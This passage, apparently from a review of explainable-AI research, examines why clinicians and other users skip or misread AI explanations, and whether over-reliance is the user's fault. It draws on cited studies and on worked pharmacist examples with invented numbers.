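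That participant's complaint could equally be an example of redundancy, where the explanation repeats what the user already knows. Another participant said that an average pharmacist did not need to see every factor the AI considered, since "some of them are just simple rules". A third objected to a counterfactual explanation, that the recommendation would change if the patient were 29, because everybody in the profession already knew it. Naiseh and colleagues compare such explanations to circular ones, such as the claim that a diet works because it helps people lose weight. Each redundant explanation wastes only a few seconds, but a reader who learns nothing from several of them has a reason to skip the next one.

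Whether an explanation is redundant depends on the reader. A newly qualified pharmacist may need a reminder that cisplatin can harm the kidneys, but an experienced one does not. The researchers suggest that a tool should adapt its explanations to what it has already told each user. But a familiar reason can be the decisive one. A tool that stops mentioning kidney function because the pharmacist knows the risk may fail to mention it when the kidney result is out of date.

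Perceived complexity is the judgement that an explanation would take too long to understand. People judge this before reading, often from length alone. One participant ignored a global explanation, remarking "I won't bother digging what does that mean", but read a much shorter counterfactual explanation. People who start a long list may stop after a few items, so the order matters. If a tool ranks factors by their usual importance, an unusual drug interaction could be ninth on the list even when it should decide the case.

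Shortening an explanation to make it simpler can also make it more redundant, because the items that remain are likely to be the ones every pharmacist already knows. It would be better to keep what is unusual about the patient.

The last cause is lack of context, meaning that users cannot connect the explanation to their own work. The participant who had complained about simple rules also skipped a global explanation, and wanted to see how the items of patient information were related in order to judge whether the explanation was valid. For this person, the explanations contained too little that a pharmacist would use. A pharmacist already knows that kidney function and dose matter, and would find it more useful to learn that a particular dose is too high for a patient with a particular kidney result.

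The five causes therefore overlap, so it is hard to tell from the study whether a hospital should first shorten explanations, rewrite them or give staff more time.

### When people ask for an explanation

Another way to study curiosity is to hide the explanation and see who asks for it. *Impact of EXplainable AI on Trust Evolution with AI Error Severity* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) did this with a simulated airport baggage check. Participants looked at X-ray images, saw whether an AI had detected an illicit object such as a knife, and decided whether to agree. They could also open the bag to find out for certain, but this added a ten-second delay. In some groups, participants were first asked whether they wanted to know the reason for the AI's result.

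The AI was right about the first 12 bags, wrong about the next three and right about the last 24. For some participants the three errors were all false alarms, and for others they were all misses. The researchers chose bags that were easy to judge, so that people would notice the errors.

Participants requested more explanations when the AI raised a false alarm and fewer when it missed an object, even though missing a weapon is the more dangerous mistake. For a false alarm, the explanation was a picture, either a heat map of the area the AI had focused on or images of similar objects from its training. For a miss, it was one sentence stating that the AI had found nothing that looked like an illicit object. The researchers think participants may not have asked for this sentence again because they had already read it. If so, they skipped the explanation because it was redundant, which was sensible.

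In a pilot study, participants also asked more often about difficult bags, where objects overlapped or lay at odd angles. These results fit the suggestion that people want explanations when they are surprised or unsure.

After the errors, participants asked for explanations less often than they had at the start. Wang and colleagues suggest that this may reflect a decline in trust, but familiarity is at least as likely a cause. By then participants had had 15 chances to see an explanation, and most questionnaire ratings of trust were more favourable at the end of the study than at the beginning. The analysis also left out eight of the 79 people in these groups because they had not asked for explanations both before and after the errors, so we can learn little from it about the people who skipped explanations most consistently.

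### The effort of checking

People who ask about hard cases and ignore familiar sentences appear to be weighing what an explanation offers against the effort of reading it. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) developed this idea into a theory in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* and tested it in five studies with 731 people in total. They argue that over-reliance is a strategic choice, though not always a conscious one, whereas many researchers had attributed it to bias or mental laziness. In their theory, people can accept the AI's answer, do the task alone, or use the explanation to check the answer, and they tend to pick the option with the best balance of benefit and effort.

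The theory could explain why so many earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations. If an AI estimates the calories in a photograph of a meal and lists the ingredients and their calories as its explanation, checking the list takes about as much work as making one's own estimate, so the explanation gives people no new reason to check the AI's estimate. The census experiment by Zhang and colleagues may have had the same problem, since reading a bar chart about eight facts is hardly easier than reading the eight facts.

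Vasconcelos and colleagues varied the effort using mazes with four possible exits. The AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone in a pilot study. Its explanation was a highlighted path through the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully could see the mistake.

Easy mazes measured 10 by 10 squares, medium ones 25 by 25 and hard ones 50 by 50. In the easy and medium mazes, people who saw the highlighted path accepted wrong suggestions about as often as people who saw only the suggested exit. In the hard mazes, where tracing a marked path takes far less effort than finding one, people who saw the highlighted path accepted fewer wrong suggestions.

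Other studies varied how hard the explanation was to check and how much a correct answer earned. Some participants got the path as written directions ("left, up, right, up"), which they had to match to the maze step by step. Others got a highlight that turned blue after passing through a wall. The easier an explanation was to check, the more it reduced over-reliance. Over-reliance also fell when correct answers earned more money. In the last study, the researchers measured the monetary value people placed on the help. People valued explanations more when the maze was harder or the explanation was easier to understand.

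The researchers had predicted that the highlighted path would reduce over-reliance in medium mazes as well, but it did not. They could reply that the path saved too little effort, but they could say the same whenever an explanation fails, unless someone measures the effort separately. Mazes also suit explanations unusually well, because anyone can see that a path through a wall is wrong, whereas a bar chart for a wrong recommendation about cisplatin may look normal.

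The theory also distinguishes skipping an explanation from over-relying on the AI. A person who solves an easy maze alone has skipped the explanation without relying on the AI. The intensive-care doctors who compared the AI's dose with their own may have done much the same.

### When reading pays

A simple calculation shows how these considerations combine. Let p be the chance that the recommendation is wrong, d the chance that reading the explanation reveals the error, L the loss if the error goes through, and c the cost of reading. Reading pays if

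p × d × L > c

Suppose the tool is wrong in 5% of cases, the explanation reveals 30% of the errors that the pharmacist would otherwise let through, and reading it takes 40 seconds. Reading is then worthwhile only if L is greater than 40 ÷ (0.05 × 0.3) = 2,667 seconds, meaning that letting an error through is worse than losing about 44 minutes of work. Over a hundred prescriptions, reading every explanation takes 67 minutes and catches an average of 1.5 errors, which is the same 44 minutes per error.

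The numbers are invented, but they show how much each part matters.

| Situation | Chance of error (p) | Chance that reading reveals it (d) | Reading time (c) | Loss must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 5% | 30% | 40 seconds | 44 minutes |
| Shorter explanation, just as revealing | 5% | 30% | 10 seconds | 11 minutes |
| Explanation that makes errors obvious | 5% | 90% | 40 seconds | 15 minutes |
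| Explanation that mostly repeats what the user knows | 5% | 5% | 40 seconds | 4 hours 27 minutes |
| Less reliable tool | 20% | 30% | 40 seconds | 11 minutes |
| More reliable tool | 1% | 30% | 40 seconds | 3 hours 42 minutes |

Most causes of skipping affect how users weigh the effort of reading an explanation against the chance of learning something from it. Complexity and time pressure make reading harder, while redundancy and lack of context make it less likely to reveal anything. Reactance fits less well, because someone who resents an explanation may refuse to read it even when reading would be worth the effort.

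The problem in the last row of the table grows as AI improves. Users of a tool that is wrong 1% of the time have one-fifth as much reason to read each explanation as users of a tool that is wrong 5% of the time. The remaining errors may be just as harmful, and fewer people will be looking for them.

An error with a chemotherapy drug could easily be worse than losing 44 minutes, or even four hours, so by this calculation the pharmacist should read the explanation. But she is the one who spends the 40 seconds, while the patient bears most of the harm from an error, which complicates the question of whether skipping is ever reasonable. She also has to guess the numbers, because she cannot know how informative an explanation is until she has read it. She will judge by the previous ones, so a run of uninformative explanations may lead her to skip a useful one.

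When deciding whether to read an explanation, a user should consider how likely this particular recommendation is to be wrong, given everything they have noticed so far. A recommendation that contradicts the pharmacist's own view is more likely to be wrong than one that agrees with it, so it makes sense for her to read more when she is surprised. A confidence score can serve the same purpose. One person Warren and colleagues interviewed said it could help decide "how much research I should put in myself".

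In Kim and colleagues' data, tasks in which people opened a source took 2.11 minutes on average, compared with 1.08 minutes for the rest, and people got 60.1% of them right instead of 49.2%. If opening a source caused both differences, it took 62 extra seconds and raised accuracy by 10.9 percentage points. It would then be worthwhile only if a right answer were worth about nine and a half minutes of a participant's time. Every participant received the same $3.75 for a session of about 15 minutes, however many answers they got right. Given this flat pay, the 45 people who opened a source every time are more surprising than the 189 who never did. Experiments with flat pay may therefore overstate how often people skip explanations when mistakes have consequences for them.

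The formula compares reading the explanation only with skipping it and accepting the recommendation. If looking up the latest kidney result takes the pharmacist 20 seconds and would reveal more errors than reading the explanation, she should do that instead.

Reading an explanation can also introduce errors. Suppose the tool is right on 95 of 100 prescriptions, and its explanations lead the pharmacist to reject 2% of those correct recommendations. Reading would still catch 1.5 of the tool's errors on average, but it would create 1.9 new ones. If both kinds of error were equally serious, she would do better to skip the explanations, even if reading them took no time.

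## How users misapply explanations they have read

Naiseh's team saw doctors and pharmacists misapply explanations in five ways: misinterpretation, confirmatory search, rushed understanding, habit and mistrust. Experiments have tested misinterpretation and rushed understanding fairly directly, but there is much less evidence about habit and mistrust.

### Misreading the numbers

Naiseh and colleagues think participants misinterpreted explanations because they relied on what they already knew. This could explain why one participant called 44% certainty a good value, since a cancer drug that helps 44% of patients may well be worth giving. That mistake leads to over-reliance. The participants who thought the tool might be judging prescriptions on blood tests alone began to distrust it, which leads to under-reliance.

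Importance scores, which show how much each factor counted in the tool's calculation, are easy to misread. In interviews for Naiseh's thesis, one participant wanted to know "what it means to have a patient age with 35% influence". The figure describes the tool's calculation, not age's share of the patient's risk. Participants misread charts of these scores even though the researchers had given them a presentation with examples beforehand.

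Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested how well people recognise what an explanation leaves out. They showed 200 people four kinds of explanation for a tool that predicts disease risk. For each one, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them.

With a ranking of factors by overall importance, 68% of participants judged the first kind of statement correctly. The ranking did not settle whether raising a person's body mass index and insulin would raise their predicted risk of diabetes, because it showed how much the tool used each factor but not in which direction. Participants were best at recognising such open statements when given counterfactual explanations, but even then only 39% got them right. With the ranking, people who failed to recognise that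 a statement was open were more confident than people who did, so they would have had little reason to check.

The test may overstate the problem, because people taking a quiz expect most questions to have a definite answer. "Cannot infer" was correct for four of the eight statements, but participants chose it less than twice on average.

Users also misread displays of uncertainty. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller et al., 2026), 16 ward managers and nurses used a tool that forecast how much care patients would need. A line showed the forecast, and a shaded band around it showed the range of likely values, so a wide band meant an uncertain forecast. When asked which days were the most or least uncertain, participants often picked the days when the band was highest or lowest and ignored its width. Their scores on these questions averaged 0.31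 and 0.38 out of 1, compared with 0.94 for spotting days that needed a staffing change. A planner who makes this mistake will doubt the forecast on busy days and trust it on quiet ones, however uncertain it is.

### Reading a counterfactual as a cause

According to the cisplatin counterfactual, the tool would have changed its recommendation to "confirm" if the patient's kidney clearance had been 60. This is true of the tool, but the pharmacist may take it as a fact about the patient and conclude that cisplatin becomes safe once the reading reaches 60.

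Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, explain why most AI models do not support causal conclusions. The models learn which facts tend to go together, and a fact can predict an outcome without causing it. Sometimes the outcome causes the fact, as when people buy expensive clothes because they earn a lot. Techniques that keep a model simple can also remove a real cause from it or reduce that cause's weight.

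A prescription tool could have the same problem. If doctors refer patients with failing kidneys to a specialist, the tool may learn that a referral predicts "reject". A counterfactual explanation could then correctly state that the tool would have recommended "confirm" without the referral. Cancelling the referral would change the output but would not improve the patient's kidney function. An importance chart could lead users to make the same mistake if "referral" has the longest bar.

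In the first of Tešić and Hahn's two experiments, 93 people advised a friend called Tom who wanted a higher salary. One group considered nine factors, such as education and owning an office plant, without hearing about any AI. Another learned that an AI had predicted Tom earned less than £30,000. A third group also saw a counterfactual for each factor, for example that the AI would have predicted a salary of at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant.

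Participants rated whether they expected people with each factor to earn more, and whether Tom should act on that factor to raise his salary. Those who saw counterfactuals recommended action more strongly than either other group. But they did not rate the factors as reliably better predictors of salary than did the group that saw only the AI's prediction. The counterfactuals therefore seem to have changed what people thought would raise Tom's salary, rather than how well they thought each factor predicted salary.

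A second experiment with 271 people found the same effect. In that experiment, a note explaining that AI systems learn correlations, which need not be causes, lowered the recommendations to about the level of the groups that saw only a prediction. The effect in the first experiment was small, and no group saw a different type of explanation, so these results do not show that counterfactuals mislead people more than importance scores do.

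The nurse-scheduling tool also had a note explaining that a wider band meant a more uncertain forecast, but people kept misreading the band. This may be partly because the tool's note was behind an information button, whereas Tešić and Hahn gave theirs its own page and repeated it before the questions. The nurses also had to apply their note to an unfamiliar graph, which is harder than remembering a warning.

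Another option is to change the form of the counterfactual. *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) compared two forms in an experiment with 236 people who estimated Dutch house prices with an AI's help. A point counterfactual gives one value for each factor, such as a living area of 92 square metres, at which the prediction would change by a set amount. An interval counterfactual gives a range, such as 88 to 97 square metres. A third group saw importance scores, and a fourth saw no explanation.

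Participants first estimated the prices of 20 houses while looking at the AI's prediction. Only the interval group's estimates were reliably closer to the true prices than those of the group with no explanation. The three types of explanation did not differ significantly from one another, although the researchers claim that interval counterfactuals are superior. They treat accuracy on this task as a sign of understanding, but participants could also have improved by copying the AI's prediction more closely.

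In a later task that tested understanding better, participants saw 20 more houses without the AI's output and guessed what it would predict. No group did reliably better than another. For a final 30 houses, they chose between making their own estimate and letting the AI decide. People in the interval group let the AI decide more often than those with no explanation, but only when they could see all the facts about the house. The study did not vary the AI's accuracy, so it could not show whether this extra reliance was justified.

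A range might still help the pharmacist by making 60 look less like a medical threshold. This is a guess, because the house-price experiment did not test whether people drew causal conclusions.

### Looking for support

One pharmacist in the think-aloud study, shown similar past cases as an explanation, said, "I would look for the examples that I've already experienced in the past". This confirmatory search can be a sensible way to start, because the pharmacist knows those patients and their outcomes. It becomes a problem if the unfamiliar cases are the ones that turned out badly.

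Almost any detailed explanation offers some support for both answers. If a chart has six bars pointing towards "reject" and four towards "confirm", a pharmacist who already favours either answer can find several reasons to stick with it. Naiseh and colleagues note that people are more prone to look for support for what they already think when they have more information to choose from, so a fuller explanation could make the problem worse.

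The researchers link confirmatory search to over-trust, but its effect depends on the user's initial view. The pharmacist will find reasons to follow a wrong recommendation if she has made the same mistake as the tool, and to reject a correct one if she disagrees with it.

Rollwagen and colleagues describe a skin cancer screening experiment by Cao and others that suggests presentation can help. Showing the model's uncertainty as a frequency, such as "7 out of 10", reduced the influence of confirmation bias and helped people adjust their reliance.

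### One chart, four decisions

Suppose the tool recommends rejecting a cisplatin prescription and shows an importance chart for the patient. An antibiotic that strains the kidneys contributes 30 points towards "reject", and a kidney clearance of 42 contributes 25. A normal blood count contributes 15 points towards "confirm", and a standard dose 10. The net result is 30 points towards "reject".

A pharmacist who reads the chart correctly learns which facts the tool relied on. She sees that it relied heavily on the kidney result, so she checks that the result is current. If she reads the chart as a causal rule, she decides that the antibiotic is the problem because it has the longest bar. She asks the doctor to stop it and confirms the prescription. If she reads only to confirm her first view, she looks for the bars that match it and doesn't change her mind.

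The table shows what happens in two versions of the case. In one, 42 is the latest kidney result and the prescription is unsafe. In the other, a newer result of 75 has arrived and the prescription is safe, so the tool is wrong.

| How she reads the chart | Latest result is 42 ("reject" is right) | Latest result is 75 ("confirm" is right) |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly | Checks the result and rejects: right | Finds the new result and confirms: right |
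| As a causal rule | Has the antibiotic stopped and confirms: wrong, because the kidneys are still weak | Has the antibiotic stopped and confirms: right by luck, though the patient loses an antibiotic |
| For confirmation, having first thought "confirm" | Confirms: wrong (under-reliance) | Confirms: right by luck |
| For confirmation, having first thought "reject" | Rejects: right by luck | Rejects: wrong (over-reliance) |

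Only the correct reading leads to a different decision when the kidney result changes. The chart is identical in both versions, so even a perfect understanding of it can only show her where to look, not what the newer result is.

### Rushed understanding

Some participants in the think-aloud study thought they understood the tool better than they did. One claimed they could predict how it worked in many cases "after reading the explanations in first two cases". These participants could not answer when the researcher asked about the details.

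Rozenblit and Keil found that people feel they know how everyday things such as bicycles and zips work until they have to explain them, and named this the illusion of explanatory depth. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the same illusion in people reading AI explanations. They ran moderated sessions with 40 people and an online study with 107, none of them chosen for technical knowledge. Participants acted as private lenders and saw 16 loan requests, each with an AI's estimate of the risk of default. Shading showed how much each fact about the borrower had raised or lowered the estimate. Participants rated their own understanding lower after the researchers had tested it.

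A hard test can shake the confidence of someone who understood well, so a drop in self-ratings does not prove an illusion. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), which discusses advice from language models, reports stronger evidence of one: Chromik's participants were also poor at predicting the AI's decisions in new cases. The paper argues that language models can easily create the same illusion because they write fluently and arrange reasons in a neat chain.

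Explanations of single cases are especially likely to create a false sense of understanding, because people turn them into general rules. The lending table used Shapley values, a method from game theory that divides a prediction among the facts behind it. Suppose a prescription tool gives a risk score of 50 to patients who have weak kidneys and also take an antibiotic that strains them, and a score of 10 to everyone else. To explain a score of 50, the method starts with a patient who has neither problem, adds the two facts in each possible order and averages what each one contributes:

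- Kidneys first: weak kidneys add 0, then the antibiotic adds 40.
- Antibiotic first: the antibiotic adds 0, then weak kidneys add 40.

Each fact contributes 20 points on average, so the chart has two equal bars. A pharmacist might conclude that stopping the antibiotic would lower the score to 30, when it would fall to 10. She might also expect the antibiotic to add 20 points for every patient, although it adds nothing for patients with healthy kidneys. Both bars are correct, but they do not show that the risk comes from the combination.

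Users who rush to understand an explanation can end up relying on the tool too much or too little, as *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025) also argues. If the pharmacist thinks she knows when the tool fails, she may stop checking it in other cases and follow its mistakes there. She may also reject a sound recommendation because it breaks a rule that the tool never used.

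### Habit and mistrust

Habit forms when a user repeats an action with good results until it becomes automatic. Naiseh and colleagues warn that doctors who have had repeated success with an AI may fail to notice a small change in its accuracy or its explanations. If a tool's accuracy falls from 95% to 90%, its errors double, but a pharmacist who screens 20 prescriptions a day will see an average of two errors instead of one, and may not recognise them.

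Habit leads users to over-rely on a tool after a run of good recommendations. Many false alarms may instead get them into the habit of dismissing the tool, so that they under-rely on it.

The think-aloud study is weak evidence for habit. Each session lasted about an hour, and half of the recommendations were wrong, so participants had little chance to see a run of successes. They may have lost interest in explanations that looked alike because they were bored. A proper test would follow clinicians for weeks and change the tool's accuracy partway through.

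Mistrust usually leads to under-reliance. People judge an explanation partly by what they know of its source, and the professionals Naiseh interviewed knew little about where the tool's explanations came from. One could not tell whether an explanation was right without knowing that it was up to date. Another said that hospital staff receive emails when a treatment is approved for a disease, and wanted to be sure the tool had the same information.

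These doubts were reasonable, and doubt is an error only when it is excessive. Naiseh and colleagues suggest that people sometimes judge a whole explanation by only its most prominent features. A pharmacist who sees age at the top of a chart might dismiss the whole explanation as crude, including a drug interaction listed lower down.

### Treating the explanation as a sign of competence

The five forms do not include the mistake of trusting a tool more just because it gives reasons.

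Social psychologists had found that people are more likely to comply with a request that comes with a justification, even an empty one. Eiband, Buschek and Krémer tested this idea on software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019). They divided 30 people into three groups, who used a prototype that gave nutrition recommendations with a real explanation, a placebo explanation (one that looks like a reason but conveys no information) or no explanation. People who saw placebo explanations reported similar levels of trust to people who saw real ones.

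With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a difference between real and placebo explanations. It also measured what people felt about the system, which may not match how they would act on its advice. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues obtained a different result in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, which asked people to judge whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Some participants saw bogus explanations, which sounded plausible but did not reflect how the AI had reached its prediction. They were less likely to follow the AI than participants who saw no explanation, and people tended to stick with their own intuition. Perhaps explanations influence people less when they already have an opinion.

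In the nurse-scheduling study, Rollwagen and colleagues looked for this effect in professionals working on a familiar task. They gave the 16 participants a shift plan and six suggested changes to accept or decline one by one. Everyone wore eye-tracking glasses and did the task once with short explanations, such as "reduction of overstaffing", and once without.

With explanations, the share of time participants spent looking at the suggestions rose from 18.7% to 23.8%, while the share they spent on the shift plan fell from 73.2% to 65.3%. They accepted an average of 4.50 suggestions with explanations and 4.44 without, and were about equally confident in their decisions. Rollwagen and colleagues conclude that the explanations replaced independent checking, and that participants used them as reassurance instead of evaluating them.

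This pattern would be worrying, because the information needed to judge a suggested change was in the shift plan. But the eye-tracking analysis treated each suggestion and its explanation as one area, so people may have looked there longer because there was more to read. The total time they spent on the plan did not reliably change. Three participants never noticed the explanations, so they could not have been reassured by them. Reassurance should also have made people accept more suggestions or feel more confident, and neither happened. The paper's interpretation is plausible, but a small change in where people looked is not enough to establish it.

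### The experiment with 41 practitioners

*How the different explanation classes impact trust calibration* (Naiseh, Al-Thani and colleagues, 2023) measured how explanations affected clinical decisions. In the study, 26 doctors and 15 pharmacists each screened ten fictional prescriptions, making 410 decisions in total. They saw each of four types of explanation, and a version with no explanation, once with a correct recommendation from the AI tool and once with an incorrect one. They also rated the tool after every decision. Naiseh's thesis gives the detailed figures.

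The thesis reports accuracy and agreement for each type. Because half of the recommendations were right, these two figures are enough to work out how often people accepted right and wrong ones:

right recommendations accepted = agreement + accuracy − 50%

wrong recommendations accepted = agreement − accuracy + 50%

For global explanations, this gives 70.7 + 72.0 − 50 = 92.7% of right recommendations and 70.7 − 72.0 + 50 = 48.7% of wrong ones. The last column of the table shows how understandable people rated the tool, from 1 to 5.

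| Explanation | Accuracy | Agreement | Right recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations accepted | Understandability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8% | 50.0% | about 60% | about 40% | 2.0 |
| Local | 70.7% | 69.5% | 90% | 49% | 2.4 |
| Example-based | 72.0% | 68.3% | 90% | 46% | 3.4 |
| Counterfactual | 73.2% | 69.5% | 93% | 46% | 3.6 |
| Global | 72.0% | 70.7% | 93% | 49% | 2.2 |

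(The acceptance rates without an explanation are approximate because the published figures do not quite fit together. They imply that people accepted 24.5 of the 41 right recommendations.)

Every type of explanation raised both accuracy and agreement, but people still accepted nearly half of the wrong recommendations. A main finding of *How the different explanation classes impact trust calibration* is that explanations can lead users to over-rely on AI.

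The figures are more favourable to explanations than that finding suggests. Acceptance of right recommendations rose by about 30 percentage points, while acceptance of wrong ones rose by six to nine, which could be due to chance. Explanations therefore greatly reduced under-reliance and left over-reliance about the same or slightly worse. Because the tool was wrong half the time, accepting more recommendations at random would not have raised accuracy, so the explanations must have helped people judge some of the cases.

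People found the tool hardly more understandable with a global explanation than with none, yet they agreed with it about as often as they did with the explanation types they understood much better. They do not seem to have taken the global explanation as a sign of competence, since they rated the tool's technical competence at 2.8 out of 5 with a global explanation, 2.9 with no explanation and 3.5 with counterfactuals. Ratings of reliability did not differ significantly between conditions.

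If practitioners did treat global explanations as a sign of competence, it affected their decisions but not their stated opinions. They may instead have learned something useful from a ranking they found hard to follow, which would also explain why their accuracy rose. The researchers could have tested this by giving some practitioners placebo explanations. If agreement had risen by a similar amount with no gain in accuracy, that would have suggested that people were responding to the mere presence of an explanation.

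## Whether skipping and misapplying are the user's errors

The 41 practitioners accepted nearly half of the tool's wrong recommendations, even when an explanation came with them. It is tempting to conclude that they used the explanations badly. Naiseh and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from their think-aloud study, and put the phrase "two systematic users' errors" in the paper's title. They do not spell out the argument behind the phrase, but it seems to have four steps:

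1. To calibrate trust case by case, a user needs information about whether this particular recommendation is right.
2. The explanation contains that information.
3. An attentive, competent reader would find it there.
4. Users do not find it, so the fault lies in how they use the explanation.

Few would dispute that users need such information, though they can also get it elsewhere, such as from the laboratory record. The rest of the argument is weaker. Even the most careful reader will not find information that the explanation does not contain.

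### Equally convincing explanations

Suppose again that the tool is right about 80 of 100 prescriptions and wrong about 20. The pharmacist reads every explanation closely and judges whether it is convincing. If 90% of the right recommendations and 90% of the wrong ones have convincing explanations, she will find 72 right recommendations and 18 wrong ones convincing. A recommendation with a convincing explanation is then right 80% of the time, the same as the overall rate she knew before reading.

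The table shows what happens when fewer of the wrong recommendations have convincing explanations. The last column assumes that she follows every recommendation she finds convincing and rejects the others.

| Wrong recommendations with a convincing explanation | Chance that a convincing recommendation is right | Chance that an unconvincing one is right | Her accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 80% | 74% |
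| 70% | 84% | 57% | 78% |
| 30% | 92% | 36% | 86% |

When 90% of the wrong recommendations look convincing, careful reading makes her less accurate than the tool, because she rejects eight right recommendations to catch two wrong ones. At 70%, an unconvincing explanation is some evidence of an error, but too little to justify rejecting the recommendation. Her accuracy exceeds the tool's 80% only if fewer than 60% of the wrong recommendations look convincing. An unconvincing explanation could still be a useful reason to check the patient's record.

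Some real explanations don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The intensive-care doctors in the eye-tracking study saw identical explanations for safe and unsafe doses. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* describes a method that highlights the parts of a picture that led an image classifier to its label. In a photograph of a dog, it highlighted almost the same parts for the label "husky" as for "flute".

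Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove a more general result. Let X be the facts of a case, Ŷ the AI's prediction and Z an explanation computed from the two. If R is the best average score that anyone could achieve with the information listed, then

R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ)

An ideal reasoner who has the facts and the prediction gains nothing from the explanation, because it adds no information to them. People who expect explanations to help therefore assume that users do not fully use the facts. This is reasonable for a tired pharmacist, who might overlook the kidney result until a bar chart draws her attention to it. But the chart would help by pointing to evidence about the patient, which she would still have to assess.

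Guo and colleagues also used hospital records and chest X-rays to measure how much different types of explanation reveal, on their own, about the right decision. Similar past cases revealed more than importance scores did, but every type revealed much less than the patient's own data.

The proof assumes that the reader has all the facts the tool used, but in practice she may not. For example, the laboratory record may show a kidney clearance of 75 while the chart shows that the tool used 42. She could not have learned of this mismatch from the record and the recommendation alone.

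### Explanations that let the user check the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps with a decision only to the extent that it lets the user verify the answer. The highlighted path in the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues met this standard because users could easily check it, even though finding a way out themselves was hard.

Most explanations describe how the AI reached its answer, which is different from showing that it is right. Fok and Weld give the example of an AI that labels a film review as positive and highlights the praise for the special effects. The highlights may accurately show what influenced the AI, but the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible, and a reader who looks only at the highlights will miss this. By contrast, if the question is where Einstein was born, a highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia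 is enough to verify the answer.

They give two reasons why seeing the AI's reasoning rarely exposes its mistakes. The AI may make a bad decision for a believable reason, so the reader sees nothing wrong. It may also reach the right answer for a bad reason, and an alert reader may then reject good advice. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* cites a study of news claims in which 25% of GPT-4's explanations gave an incorrect rationale for a correct label.

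To support their theory, Fok and Weld classified 29 results from earlier experiments. In all five cases where they judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, people working with the AI did better than either could alone. The same was true in three of the other 24 cases, but in those three it was also true when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

This pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld could see how each experiment had turned out when they decided which explanations allowed verification. They decided that written rationales for logical reasoning questions did not allow it. Yet in the later experiment by Cohen and colleagues, rationales for law school logic questions helped people score well above the AI. Perhaps those readers could check the rationales step by step. Fok and Weld accept that verification is a matter of degree and depends on what the reader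 already knows.

Checking an explanation can also leave open whether the AI's answer is right. If the path shown goes through a wall, that path is wrong, but the maze may still have another way out. If the task is to find the nearest of three exits, a valid path to one of them shows only that it can be reached. To tell which is nearest, the user would need to see the shortest path to each exit. Similarly, the pharmacist can verify that a kidney result is current, but this doesn't settle whether the benefit of cisplatin outweighs the risk for this patient.

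A pharmacist who follows a tool's wrong recommendation has not misread anything if the reason given is believable and the explanation offers no way to check it.

### Whether readers catch wrong advice

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) studied 240 people in Germany and Austria who had bought or evaluated used cars. Each judged whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable or too high. An AI gave its verdict on every car and was right 75% of the time. Half of the participants also saw a short written explanation.

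Explanations raised the share of correct decisions by 2.1 percentage points, from 61.8% to 63.9%. Some participants also saw separate AI verdicts based on the photographs alone and on the specifications alone. For them, explanations raised the share by 3.8 points, from 63.1% to 66.9%. The researchers describe these gains as better reliance because they count every correct decision as appropriate reliance.

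Across both groups, people followed right advice more often when they had explanations (74.6% of the time, up from 69.9%). They overrode wrong advice slightly less often (37.7%, down from 40.0%), a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers found no sign that explanations affected people differently depending on whether the AI was right.

These rates imply that explanations made people follow the AI about four percentage points more often. Since the AI was right three times in four, following it that much more often, regardless of whether it was right, would have raised accuracy by about two points, most of the average gain of 2.9 points. The rest may reflect better judgement, but each participant saw only about four wrong verdicts, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest improvement in spotting them. Every group would have been more accurate if it had always followed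 the AI.

The separate verdicts also show why it can be unfair to blame users. Participants followed the AI more often when they could see that the verdict from the photographs matched the one from the specifications. Agreement between two sources is normally a good sign, but in this experiment it did not make the AI more likely to be right. The researchers had chosen cars for which the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the two verdicts matched, and participants had little chance to discover this.

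*Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026) gave readers a fairer chance of finding the mistakes. In the experiment, 218 people rated six applicants for an office job. They saw each applicant's CV and an AI's suitability score, which was accurate for three applicants and 40% too low for the other three. Half of the participants also saw a bar chart of how five facts from the CV had affected the score.

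When the score was wrong, the chart was wrong in the same direction. One chart counted an applicant's final grade strongly against them, and their English somewhat, although the CV listed an above-average grade and fluent English. The researchers intended participants to notice such conflicts and realise that the score was too low.

Participants noticed that something was wrong, as their own ratings were on average 27 points away from the inaccurate scores, compared with 15 points from the accurate ones. But those who saw the charts stayed closer to the inaccurate scores than those who did not. The charts made little difference to how participants treated accurate scores, but made them feel that they understood the system better.

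This is good evidence that people can miss an error even when the explanation gives them a way to find it. It does not show which mistake they made, because some may have ignored the chart while others may have believed it without comparing it with the CV. Anyone who compared the chart only with the score would have seen that they matched. The finding also comes from an exploratory analysis, and the effect was small.

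In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) studied why explanations might mislead people. They asked 200 people whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000. They had altered the data so that the AI was wrong half the time, and about half the participants saw a chart explaining each of the AI's answers. On average, participants switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one about once, and from a wrong answer to the AI's right one 0.6 times.

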